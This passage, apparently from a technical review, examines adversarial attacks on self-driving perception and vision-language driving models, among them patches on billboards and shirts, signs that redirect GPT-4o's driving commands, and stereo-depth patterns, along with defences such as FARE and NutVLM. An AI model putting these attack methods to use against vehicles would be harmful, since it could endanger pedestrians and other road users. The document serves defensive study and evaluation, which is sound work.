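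Movement clearly mattered. If walking made no difference, five stops against none would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. The evidence that the perturbation mattered is much weaker. Five stops against three with the flower alone is well within chance, and so is five against one with plain shirts, which would occur about 14% of the time. The two walking pedestrians also produced slightly more stop-sign reports with the plain flower (23.0 per run) than with the perturbed one (22.3). On YOLOv5, the perturbation had raised the success rate from 0.66% to 32.57%. It seems to have added little against SimLingo, which may have mistaken a large red shape for a sign. Without the plain-shirt and unaltered-flower runs for comparison, a reader would have credited all five stops to the perturbation.

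The experiment attacked stop-sign detection, not activity recognition, and stopping wrongly is usually less dangerous than failing to stop. More worryingly, the agent reported pedestrians only 1.6 times per run when the two walkers wore the perturbed flower, compared with 4.6 times when they wore plain shirts. The researchers did not test whether the car would have given way if a walker had stepped into the road.

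The simulator moved the pedestrians according to the car's exact velocity, on a road where the car drove slowly enough for them to keep up. Two real people would find it hard to match a car's speed and keep their shirts aligned as seen from the driver's side of the windscreen.

### Patches on bus shelters and billboards

Vision-language models that recommend driving actions could be more exposed, because one model both interprets the scene and proposes what to do. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) compared three such models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA simulator. The researchers used a black-box attack, designing the patches by querying the models thousands of times.

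In one scenario, the car approached a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crossed, and a patch filling an advertising panel on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other, the car drove at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and a patch on a billboard was meant to make the model recommend turning right, into the barrier. The researchers sampled one frame every half second and counted how often the model recommended the unsafe action.

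| Model | Unsafe recommendations without a patch | With a patch | Frames mentioning the pedestrian, without a patch | With a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 76.0% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 73.5% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

The recommendation columns combine both scenarios. LeapVAD, which has a component that lists critical objects, mentioned the pedestrian in nearly half of the attacked frames. It also recommended accelerating in 68.4% of crosswalk frames, so it must have done both in at least some frames. A monitor that checks only whether the model mentions a person would miss this failure.

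The errors also came in long runs. The longest run averaged between 6.2 and 7.8 sampled frames, or more than three seconds. If a model misread 75% of frames independently, the longest run in ten frames would average about five, so the errors clustered, though not dramatically. The exact lengths are doubtful, because the billboard is visible from 80 metres, which a car at 85 km/h covers in 3.4 seconds. That is enough time for only about seven samples, fewer than the 7.8 reported.

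Fernandez and colleagues conclude that filtering errors over time would not stop these attacks, because a rule requiring three to five frames to agree would still let the errors through. This is reasonable for a filter placed directly after the model, but they did not test a planner that checks the recommendation against lidar. Although they describe the experiments as closed-loop, meaning that the car's response changes what it sees next, they scored the recommended action rather than the car's movement. A vehicle-level crosswalk test would count how often the car failed to give way.

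An attacker would rarely know which model a car uses. A companion study, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025), therefore tested each model against the patches made for the other two. At the crosswalk, a patch had a success rate of 71.7% to 84.4% against the model it was made for and 58.3% to 72.1% against the others. In both scenarios, every patch kept at least 73% of its original success rate when used against another model. The patch made for LeapVAD worked about as well on OmniDrive as on LeapVAD. Combining the models' answers reduced the success rate by 8 to 15 percentage points, to between 58% and 64%.

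Installing several models in a car therefore adds less protection than one might expect from their number. If three models each misread a scene 70% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together 34% of the time, but that figure can approach 70% when the same patch misleads them for the same reason. The researchers ran only five trials for each pairing and scenario, and all three models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters (LeapVAD also uses GPT-4), so these results provide little evidence about much larger models.

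### Written signs

A model that can read text can also be misled by words in the scene. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) varied the wording and look of signs to find ones that would make a vision-language model change its driving command. They counted an attack as successful when the model output the command the attacker wanted.

On street images that the search had not used, GPT-4o gave the attacker's command 81.9% of the time with a sign and 2.1% without one. The smaller InternVL model gave it 51.3% of the time with a sign, but already 33.1% without one. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was easier to mislead because it reads text better. If so, better reading alone will not fix the problem, because the model must also judge whether a sign has authority, as it must with gestures.

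Plain signs did not always work. When pedestrians were crossing, GPT-4o correctly chose to stop despite one sign reading "Go Onward" and another reading "Proceed". Showing the "Proceed" sign in different colours changed the model's answer. Signs in Spanish and Chinese also worked, and people nearby might not understand these and so might not report them.

The researchers then used a small robot car with a second robot blocking its way. The correct command was to stop.

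| | Told to proceed, without a sign | With a sign on the other robot | With a sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one case GPT-4o recognised the obstacle and wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but it took the sign to mean that proceeding was safe and gave the wrong command. These percentages come from photographs taken by the robot's camera in various positions and lighting, not from counts of collisions. A separate obstacle sensor that could apply the brakes would have made most of the commands harmless.

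*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), another test of written signs, gives the example of a model that was instructed to drive ahead but planned a right turn after reading "TURN RIGHT" on a billboard advertisement in an edited street picture. This can happen without anyone intending an attack. For a car that reads gestures, a similar case would be an advertisement that shows a person beckoning.

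### Models that steer the car themselves

End-to-end models may have no separate tracker to absorb an error. *AD²* (2026) reports that disturbing the camera signal in only some frames made such models drive significantly worse in closed-loop tests in CARLA. According to the paper, researchers who study attacks on driving still rarely run closed-loop tests.

Printed patches have had mixed results. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested end-to-end planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving. Patches lowered the driving score of one planner, GTRS-Dense, by at most 3.3%, although it did much worse when the attacker could alter the image digitally. *Off the Rails* attributes the small effect to the limits on a patch that must work in many scenes, rather than to general robustness in the planner. Tests on recorded driving also miss some of the danger, because a planner that steers off course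 is not then shown the view from the wrong lane.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that a visual attack can control movement. An end-to-end model drove a physical test vehicle that should always have gone straight, while researchers switched between patches associated with left, straight and right. The steering followed the patches, and the vehicle completed the full sequence in both environments tested, even though the patches appeared on a phone screen. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) summarises earlier work by Sato and colleagues, which found that patches on the road surface could make an automated lane-centring system steer a car out of its lane before the driver had time to react.

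Steering needs continuous correction, so a small error in each frame can add up to a large change of direction. A sign or a gesture usually triggers one decision, which the software can delay until it has more evidence. This difference may explain why attacks on steering have changed what the vehicle does more reliably than attacks that hide a stop sign. It also means that how often an attack fools the model in one design is a poor guide to the danger in another.

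### Half a second of false depth

Some cars estimate distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. The software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. Nearby points shift more. The distance is

Z = f · B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the lenses and d the shift in pixels.

Suppose the focal length f is 700 pixels and the distance B between the two cameras is 12 centimetres. An object 12 metres away shifts by 7 pixels between their images. If its surface has a repeating pattern, the software may match one stripe with the next. If this adds 7 pixels to the measured shift, the total is 14 and the object seems to be 6 metres away.

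*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) found that simple repeating patterns let an attacker control this error. On one commercial stereo camera, the patterns could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The weakness also affected three learned depth models and one model that combines stereo with lidar. The attack needs no adversarial perturbation in the usual sense, because the ambiguity comes from how stereo matching works.

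In a real-world driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. At 30 frames a second, that would be 15 frames, and a tracker of the kind Jia and colleagues describe needs only six to accept a new object. The attack also worked in CARLA at speeds of up to 40 km/h. The team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle and used a real vehicle at a controlled test site, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that similar errors can occur naturally, for example near a striped fence, and that hard braking could endanger the traffic behind.

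Emergency braking is a vehicle-level result, which most of the patch studies lack. The study did not involve a recogniser, but it bears on one of the main safeguards against misread gestures. If the car misreads a gesture as "come forward" and starts moving, its distance measurements should make it stop before it reaches a person. A car that measures distance only with stereo cameras would lose that protection if an attacker made the person seem 20 metres farther away. Lidar that can brake the car independently would still protect the person.

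### Tests on cars that people can buy

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, in which altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one car's system in real driving conditions. A test of one car could not show how common the weakness was.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in 2025. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign, and built each one on two public detectors. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times.

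The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, it worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when attacks were moved between models. The original figures also did not predict which attack would work. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed against every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, accounted for one of the two successful combinations.

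#### A memory for signs

The researchers found that three of the four cars kept signs in memory. They displayed a sign in front of a car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. The car still behaved as if the sign were there, and dropped it from memory only after passing.

Such a memory makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. Divide the approach into m stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and let f be the chance that the attack succeeds in a given stretch. To hide a sign, the attack has to succeed in all of them. To fake one, it needs only a single success:

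chance of hiding = fᵐ

chance of faking = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With five stretches and an f of 50%, the chance of hiding a sign is 3% and the chance of faking one is 97%. When the researchers applied a more detailed version of this calculation to published white-box attacks, the success rate of one hiding attack fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. Another team's attacks had seemed better at hiding signs than at faking them, but the calculation gave success rates of 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for faking. The formulas again assume that the stretches are independent, so a pattern that works over the whole approach would hide a sign more often than they predict.

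Memory cannot be the whole explanation for the low success rate. The one car that did not store detected stop signs resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while the car that was fooled twice did store them. The test speed may also have favoured the cars. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park. At that speed a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour, so it had far more chances to detect and store the sign.

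These systems display a sign to the driver, and an attack counted as successful if the display failed to show the sign at the right moment. The tests did not measure whether a car failed to stop, so they do not show how a driverless car would behave. They are still better evidence about commercial perception than tests on laboratory detectors.

How a car stores an officer's gestures affects how long an attack must last. If the car stores "stop" until something releases it, an attacker has to hide the signal during the whole approach. If it stores "come forward" in the same way, one brief misreading could be enough to send it into the junction. A test should therefore measure separately how long the car retains each command, and include attacks that last only a few frames.

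### What a simulator, a test track and a commercial car can establish

Researchers can use a simulator to establish how an error spreads through a particular driving program. They can repeat a run with only the pattern changed, put a pedestrian in front of a car without endangering anyone, and read the output of each component. *Dynamic Deception* used a simulator to separate the effects of the shirts, the flower, the perturbation and the walking. The result applies to the program in the simulator, which is rarely the one in a commercial car. Only one of the 27 agents that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues considered obeyed stop signs properly, so a test with any of the others would have measured the behaviour of a program that already drove badly.

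Simulated pictures can also differ from real ones in lighting, printing and camera noise. In the 2023 study, Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by filming printed signs outdoors, measuring how often each detector found them at each distance, and using those rates in the simulator. But they dropped detections at random within each distance range, which treats the frames in a range as independent. This could understate the effect of a pattern that misleads the detector for several frames in a row.

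A track test can show that an effect persists with real light, sensors and brakes. The stereo-depth study did this for emergency braking, and *Beyond Crash* did so for steering on its test vehicle. One clear success proves that an attack is physically possible. It doesn't show how likely the attack is to succeed on a road, because the researchers choose the weather, the speed and the position of the pattern, and usually keep other traffic away. A test with a small robot in a corridor is even weaker evidence, because the robot lacks a car's speed, braking distance and independent safety systems.

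Only a test on a commercial car can establish how that product behaves with the software installed at the time. The test includes tracking and other features that outside researchers may not know about, such as the memory for signs. However, the researchers usually cannot see why an attack failed. The pattern may have been poorly suited to the car's detector, or the detector may have missed the sign briefly and the memory corrected the error. Three failures in three attempts are also weak evidence that an attack doesn't work, since an attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row. A later software update can make the car more or less vulnerable.

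The car's manufacturer can combine these methods, because it can run the production software in a simulator and record the same internal signals on a track. To test a road worker's "stop" gesture, it would need to record the recogniser's output in every frame, when the planner changed its decision, whether another sensor intervened, and how far the car moved. It would also need to repeat the runs with an ordinary jacket and with a harmless pattern of the same size and colour. No manufacturer appears to have published such a test for gestures.

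## Training the recogniser to resist attack without labels for the unseen classes

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. At each step, the program attacks a batch of labelled pictures and then adjusts the model to give the right answers for the attacked versions. This requires pictures and correct labels, and the developer may have neither for an unseen activity. Defences for zero-shot models therefore train the model on other classes and depend on the resistance carrying over to the unseen ones.

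### Why resisting attack takes more data

An adversarially trained network can resist attack on nearly all of its training pictures and still fail on many new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found this with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their network classified 87% of new pictures correctly before an attack but only 47% under attack.

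To explain the gap, they analysed a simple model with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Every input is a list of d numbers:

x = y · θ + noise

Here θ is a fixed pattern the learner has to estimate, and the noise in each number follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. The learner flips the sign of the examples from class −1 and averages all the examples to get w, its estimate of θ. It then classifies a new input x by the sign of w · x.

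Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. With a single training example, the score w · x for a new input from class +1 averages about 10,000 and typically varies by about 2,600, so its sign is almost always right. Most of the estimate w is noise, but the noise largely cancels out when the new input is also random. If an attacker shifts each number in the input by 0.4 in the harmful direction, the effects add up and lower the score by about 16,300, so the classifier is nearly always wrong. If the learner averages ten examples, w contains less noise, the same attack lowers the score by only about 6,000, and the classifier nearly always resists it.

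Schmidt and colleagues proved the general result. In this model, one example can be enough for 99% ordinary accuracy, while 99% accuracy under attack takes a number of examples proportional to

ε² · √d

where ε is the largest shift the attacker can make to each number. They also proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any classifier does little better than guessing under attack. For a picture made of 150,000 numbers, √d is about 390.

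Real pictures are not Gaussian, so the figure of 390 does not predict how much more data a recogniser needs. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed data in which every number is +1 or −1, and found that a simple rounding step removed the need for extra examples. This may explain why resisting attacks is easier on black-and-white handwritten digits. More data is not certain to help either, since *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that it can widen the gap between a robust model and an ordinary one.

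### How unlabelled pictures help, and why they may not help here

In 2019 several teams independently found that much of the extra data needs no labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into two parts, which give the bound

error under attack ≤ ordinary error + instability

Instability is the share of inputs on which an attack can change the model's answer, whether or not that answer was right. On CIFAR-10, the network that Schmidt and colleagues trained had an error rate of 13% on unaltered images, and the attack added 40 percentage points. Reducing the error on unaltered images requires labels, but a program can measure and reduce instability using unlabelled images.

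Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained an ordinary classifier on labelled pictures, used it to label 500,000 more, and trained a new model adversarially on both sets. With a perturbation budget of 8 brightness levels, accuracy under attack rose from 55.4% to 62.5%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. On photographs of house numbers, adding 531,000 pictures raised accuracy under attack from 75.3% to 86.0% with the classifier's labels and to 86.4% with the true labels.

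The extra pictures can help even when their labels are poor. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, found that the pictures still added 6.3 percentage points of accuracy under attack when the first classifier had mislabelled 48% of them. They also proved that in the Gaussian model one labelled example is enough if the learner has enough unlabelled ones.

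These gains depended on finding suitable pictures. Both teams took theirs from a collection of 80 million web images, most of which showed none of the ten classes, and used a classifier trained on those classes to select the relevant ones. With 200,000 selected pictures, the model that Uesato and colleagues trained reached 53.4% accuracy under their strongest attack. With 500,000, accuracy fell to 49.0%, which they attributed to the larger number of pictures from other classes. Carmon and colleagues showed that in the Gaussian model, if only a share α of the unlabelled examples is relevant, learning requires 1/α times as many relevant examples as it would if all were relevant. The total therefore grows by a factor of 1/α², which is a hundredfold if one example in ten is relevant.

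This remedy does not extend to zero-shot recognition, because a developer may have no pictures of an unseen activity. Even if a fleet's recordings contain a few, the developer has no classifier that can pick them out. If a flagman's signal appeared in one clip out of 10,000, the formula would require 100 million times as many clips as a perfectly selected set. This overestimates the number needed for road video, because the formula treats irrelevant data as pure noise, while clips of other people still contain useful information about arms and palms. Defences for zero-shot recognisers rely on this overlap between classes.

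### Training on seen classes and testing on unseen ones

Zhang and colleagues trained their model, ATZSL, only on seen classes. One part of the network extracts features from the picture and another processes a class description. A third part takes both results and outputs a score for how well they match. For every labelled picture x with correct class y, training minimises

α · L(x, y, P) + (1 − α) · max L(x′, y, P)

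L is the loss, P is the set of descriptions of the seen classes, and x′ is any version of the picture within the perturbation budget. The weight α was 0.5, so unaltered and attacked pictures counted equally. Leaving out the unaltered pictures made the results worse.

To find the maximum, a three-step gradient attack looks for the x′ with the highest loss, and the training program then adjusts the network to lower the loss on that x′. The attack's budget varied from picture to picture, up to 4 brightness levels. At test time, the descriptions of unseen classes replace or join those of the seen classes.

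Resistance to attack can carry over to unseen classes because they share attributes with seen ones. A network that learns to detect stripes reliably in attacked images of tigers may also do so in attacked images of zebras. In the road worker example, training would have to include activities in which a palm faces the car, because the difference between "stop" and "come forward" depends on that attribute. Without such activities, training would do little to keep the network's detection of the palm stable under attack.

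In a second version, Zhang and colleagues attacked the class descriptions instead of the pictures. They limited the straight-line distance between the original and altered lists of attribute values. The largest limit for birds was 54. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 312 attributes, each moves by about 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. They trained this version separately, so the results don't show how one model would cope with both kinds of attack.

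The table gives the results under the repeated gradient attack at the largest budget tested. Each score is the harmonic mean of performance with and without the attack.

| Test | Undefended version | ATZSL |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, attacked pictures, only unseen classes as answers | 19.2 | 40.6 |
| Birds, attacked pictures, only unseen classes as answers | 14.7 | 37.7 |
| Birds, attacked descriptions, only unseen classes as answers | 3.7 | 18.3 |
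| Animals, attacked pictures, all classes as answers | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| Birds, attacked pictures, all classes as answers | 1.6 | 15.3 |

The improvement is large, but a combined score overstates the defended model's safety. A combined score of 40.6 means accuracy under attack was between 25% and 41%, depending on accuracy without an attack. When the model could also choose seen classes, as it could on a road, the score under attack for animals was at most 13.9%.

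Zhang and colleagues describe both the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures and the extra computing as negligible, but their timings show that training took roughly three times as long. One iteration on the animal photographs took 378 seconds, including 226 spent generating the attacked pictures. They did not test video or human activities.

#### Whether the attacks were strong enough

ATZSL does not round values or make random choices, so an attacker can compute useful gradients without a specially adapted method. Zhang and colleagues tested it with five white-box attacks and one black-box attack, which was thorough for 2019. But the iterative attacks ran for only nine steps, while Kim and Um used 100 on CLIP. The main iterative attack was also used in training, and its budget in testing never exceeded the training maximum of 4.

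The true scores under attack are probably lower than those in the table. On animals with a budget of 1, ATZSL scored 51.5 against the repeated attack but 50.7 against the one-step attack, and it also scored higher against the repeated attack with a budget of 2. A repeated attack should do at least as much damage as a single step, so nine steps probably did not find the worst perturbations. The differences are small and don't suggest that the whole improvement is an illusion.

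A better test would use more steps, several starting points and larger budgets. It would also include the attack that Peng, Ye and colleagues later aimed at the balance between seen and unseen classes, because ATZSL was weakest when both were possible answers.

### Fine-tuning CLIP with and without class names

A developer can fine-tune an existing vision-language model, which means training it a little further on new data. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025), the first method to address zero-shot robustness in such models was TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022. TeCoA attacks labelled photographs from ImageNet, a large set of images of everyday objects and animals. It then trains CLIP's image network to match each attacked photograph with the text for its correct class.

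Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, identified a weakness in TeCoA for unseen classes. TeCoA adjusts the image features to separate a fixed set of ImageNet class names, and nothing in its loss preserves how the features relate to any other text. Tuning could remove a feature that helps to tell "stop" from "come forward" if that feature isn't needed to separate the ImageNet classes.

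Their own method, FARE, uses no labels or class names. For each picture x it minimises

max ‖φ(x′) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ₀ is CLIP's original image network, φ is the copy being tuned, and x′ is any version of the picture within the budget. In other words, the tuned network should produce the same features for an attacked picture as the original network produced for the unaltered one. This is the instability part of the error from the 2019 theory, with the original CLIP supplying the answers.

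Schlarmann and colleagues also proved a bound that explains why this helps with unlisted classes. If a picture's feature vector moves by a distance D, its cosine with any text changes by at most 2D divided by the vector's length. In the road worker example, "stop" scores 0.89 and "come forward" 0.83. "Stop" keeps the higher score if each score changes by less than 0.03, which the proof guarantees when the vector moves by less than 1.5% of its length. The guarantee covers any wording, but it doesn't show whether tuning keeps the movement that small on a street scene.

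They tuned each model with a budget of 2 or 4 levels, then attacked it with two 100-step methods. The last three columns of the table show averages over 13 datasets not used in tuning.

| Image network | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, budget 4 | Other datasets, unaltered | Other datasets, budget 2 | Other datasets, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
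| TeCoA, tuned at 2 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, tuned at 2 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, tuned at 4 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, tuned at 4 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

Robustness carried over to classes that the tuning never covered. FARE's advantage over TeCoA was mostly in ordinary accuracy, where FARE lost 12 percentage points and TeCoA lost 19 when both were tuned at a budget of 4. Under attack at that budget, the two were about equal. The half-point difference in their averages came from PCAM, a two-class set of microscope images on which the original CLIP was barely better than guessing. Without PCAM, both models average about 31%.

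FARE was much less accurate under attack when the classes differed in small details. With a budget of 4, it was right on 74.4% of pictures in STL-10, a set of ten easily distinguished kinds of object, but on only 12.7% of pictures of car models, 12.5% of flower species and 2.6% of aircraft types. The gestures for "stop" and "come forward" also differ in details, such as the direction of a palm, so a gesture recogniser may do much worse than the 32.4% average.

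Tuning took two passes over ImageNet and used about 0.2% of the computing needed to train CLIP originally. The tests used photographs and no video or activity datasets.

#### Moving the hardened network into a larger model

Many models that answer questions about pictures use CLIP's image network. FARE's features stay close enough to CLIP's that a developer can swap in the FARE network without retraining the rest of the model. Schlarmann and colleagues did this with LLaVA, a public model that describes images. They tried to make it output each of six chosen sentences, such as advice to sell one's stocks, on 25 pictures. With a budget of 4, all 150 attempts succeeded against the original CLIP network, but none succeeded against FARE tuned at 4, even though each attack ran for 10,000 steps.

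That is less reassuring for a car, because advice about stocks has nothing to do with the picture, while an attacker at a junction might only need to change one word in a correct description. When the researchers attacked LLaVA's captions without aiming for a particular sentence, the quality score with FARE fell from 102.4 to 40.9. This was far better than the original network's score of 3.1 under attack, but many captions must still have been wrong or incomplete. The hardened network also lowered the caption score on unaltered pictures from 115.5 to 102.4, and LLaVA made more mistakes about which objects were present.

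The same replacement worked in OpenFlamingo, which the driving model Dolphins is built on. A developer could try it in Dolphins, but Schlarmann and colleagues did not test any driving models.

#### Later methods

Most later work aims to keep more of CLIP's ordinary accuracy. The confidence-aware method compares the tuned model's predictions for attacked pictures with those of the original CLIP and gives more weight to the hardest examples. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) guides the tuning with better text than class-name templates. Both methods tune a trained CLIP, which is then tested on other datasets.

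*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces TRAG and compares it with seven earlier methods after tuning on captioned web pictures. On unaltered pictures, TRAG had the best or equal-best accuracy in most tests. It beat TeCoA by as much as 25 percentage points, but its lead over the best of the other methods was always less than four points. The loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures has therefore fallen a good deal since 2022, though recent gains are small.

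*Double Visual Defense* (2025) argues that briefly tuning a pretrained model on attacked pictures causes the large drops in accuracy on unaltered ones. Its model, ΔCLIP, instead trains on attacked pictures from the start of pretraining and learns to match them with their captions. The paper reports that ΔCLIP keeps CLIP's zero-shot ability and is much more robust, including when it serves as the image network in LLaVA.

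This approach suits unseen activities better in principle, because captions cover far more of the world than ImageNet's class names do. It also takes much more compute, because each attack step requires another pass through the network. Even a two-step attack roughly triples the compute needed for pretraining, which is already about 500 times what FARE needs. A carmaker would probably have to use a model that someone else had trained this way. Rare gestures would remain a weak point, since few captioned pictures show them.

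### Defences applied when the picture arrives

Test-time defences process each input as it arrives and leave the trained model unchanged. They are attractive here because they need no examples of the unseen classes. They include the counterattack in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, the other defences that Kim and Um tested, and purification, which tries to remove the perturbation before the model classifies the input, often by using a generative model to redraw the image.

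These defences have performed poorly against strong attacks. Uesato and colleagues noted in 2019 that purification with generative models had failed against them. Kim and Um tested defences partly on single frames of human activities, and Plinskiy and colleagues tried rotating the video. These methods also gave limited protection against the strongest attacks.

Computation is also a larger problem for defences that run at test time than for fine-tuning, because the car must do the extra work on every frame. A defence that classifies ten altered copies of each picture needs about ten times as much computation as the model alone, while a network hardened by fine-tuning, such as FARE, runs at the same speed as the original.

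#### A defence built for driving models

*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines detection, purification and a change to the prompt. A detector reconstructs the image block by block and measures the errors. Large errors suggest an attack. If they are concentrated in one connected area, the detector reports a patch, and the program covers that area in grey. If they are spread out, the detector reports a perturbation of the whole image.

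For such a perturbation, the program leaves the picture unchanged and adds words to the driving model's prompt. It uses CLIP to measure how well the picture and the prompt match. If the match is poor, it takes three gradient steps towards a better one and converts the result into the nearest words in the driving model's vocabulary. The paper's example of these added words is a string of broken words and exclamation marks, so a person can't check the correction by reading it.

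In the main test, Dolphins answered questions about driving videos. In the first two rows of the table, the score combines accuracy, language quality and a rating by a GPT model. In the two traffic-sign rows, the score is the GPT rating alone.

| Condition | No defence | NutVLM |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 45.0 | 46.8 |
| Strongest attack on the whole image | 40.9 | 41.7 |
| No attack, traffic-sign questions | 55.6 | 56.1 |
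| Strongest patch attack, traffic-sign questions | 50.9 | 53.6 |

The evidence that the defence helps against perturbations of the whole image is very weak. The reported gain under the strongest attack is less than one point, and even that may be an error. The paper gives separate scores for six kinds of question, and for the undefended model these average 42.0, not the reported average of 40.9. If the separate scores are right, the defence made the model slightly worse. It lowered the score on questions about traffic lights from 59.0 to 54.8.

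The gain without an attack is also odd. NutVLM is supposed to pass clean-looking inputs through unchanged, so any real improvement must come from clean inputs that the detector misclassified as attacked. This is plausible, since the detector was right 71.9% of the time on the driving videos. The longer prompt may help Dolphins answer questions with or without an attack.

The patch results are more convincing, since covering a patch removes the cause of the error. NutVLM improved the score by 2.8 to 6.4 points at every strength of patch attack. But if the detector mistakes a road worker's patterned jacket for a patch, the grey area covering it could hide the worker's gesture.

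Peng, Zhou and colleagues compared NutVLM with six older defences, including JPEG compression and a purification network. Under the strongest attack on the whole image, all six scored lower than no defence. The researchers left out adversarially tuned image networks such as FARE, although that comparison would have been the most useful to a developer. They call their main attack adaptive, but they describe no attack that accounted for the detector's thresholds or the added prompt.

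The system processed 0.44 frames per second on a single graphics card, or one frame every 2.3 seconds. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 30 metres in that time. The prompt correction caused little of the delay, since the system processed only 0.46 frames per second without it. The questions covered the weather, traffic lights, objects and signs, but not human gestures, and no vehicle acted on the answers.

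### Which activities gain from hardening

Hardening a model that is rarely under attack can increase its total number of errors. On the 13 datasets, FARE tuned at 4 gave up 12.0 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered pictures and gained 32.4 under attack. If q is the share of inputs under attack, the two effects balance when

12.0 · (1 − q) = 32.4 · q

which gives a q of 27%. No road comes near that figure, so by a simple count of errors the original CLIP would be the better choice.

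Errors should not all count equally for a car, however, because an attacker would aim for those that set it moving, while many accidental errors only delay it. If an average error under attack did 1,000 times as much harm as an average accidental one, hardening would reduce total harm once more than about one input in 2,700 was under attack. A developer can estimate the harm by tracing errors to the car's movement, but has little evidence of how often attacks will occur. It is therefore safer to reduce the accuracy that hardening loses on ordinary inputs until the decision to harden no longer depends on guessing that frequency.

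For activities with labels, this training can already leave accuracy on unaltered pictures almost unchanged. TeCoA tuned at 4 scored 75.2% on unaltered ImageNet pictures, slightly above the original CLIP's 74.9%, and 44.3% under attack. But it lost 19 percentage points on the datasets it was not tuned on. This strengthens the case for labelling signals such as an officer's "stop", and the developer should then also train on attacked versions of them.

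Hardening a model is much easier when labels are plentiful, as they are for predicting where other road users will go. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, defended a prediction model against a driver who slightly alters a car's path to mislead it. Their adversarial training improved predictions under attack by 46% but made predictions without an attack 3% worse. When they connected the hardened model to a planner, the attack no longer caused the collisions and off-road driving it had caused with the undefended model.

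In that task, each recording supplies its own label, because a few seconds later it shows the path the road user took. A recording has no such label for what a gesture meant, although the response of other traffic may offer a clue. Cao and colleagues also found that random choices inside the prediction model obscured gradients that were useful to the training attack. Adversarial training worked well only after they removed the randomness from the attack, and a gesture recogniser with random components would need the same precaution.

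For activities without labels, a developer could run FARE on the fleet's own road video, since FARE works on any pictures. The video would contain people, uniforms and street lighting that ImageNet mostly lacks, and it might include some of the unseen activities without anyone having to find them. But FARE trains the network to keep the original model's features, including those behind its mistakes. GPT-4o was wrong or unsure about nearly all the street gestures that Tran and colleagues showed it. Hardening a model that performs this badly would mostly make its wrong answers more stable, so ordinary recognition has to improve first.

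The training attack also has to resemble the attack the developer fears. All the fine-tuning results above concern faint changes to every pixel, while someone at the roadside is more likely to use a printed patch. To prepare for patches, the developer would have to insert them into training clips at realistic sizes and angles and make them move with the scene. With ten attack steps per clip, this would take about eleven times as much computing as ordinary training on the same video.

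## Run-time checks and what the vehicle does when it is unsure

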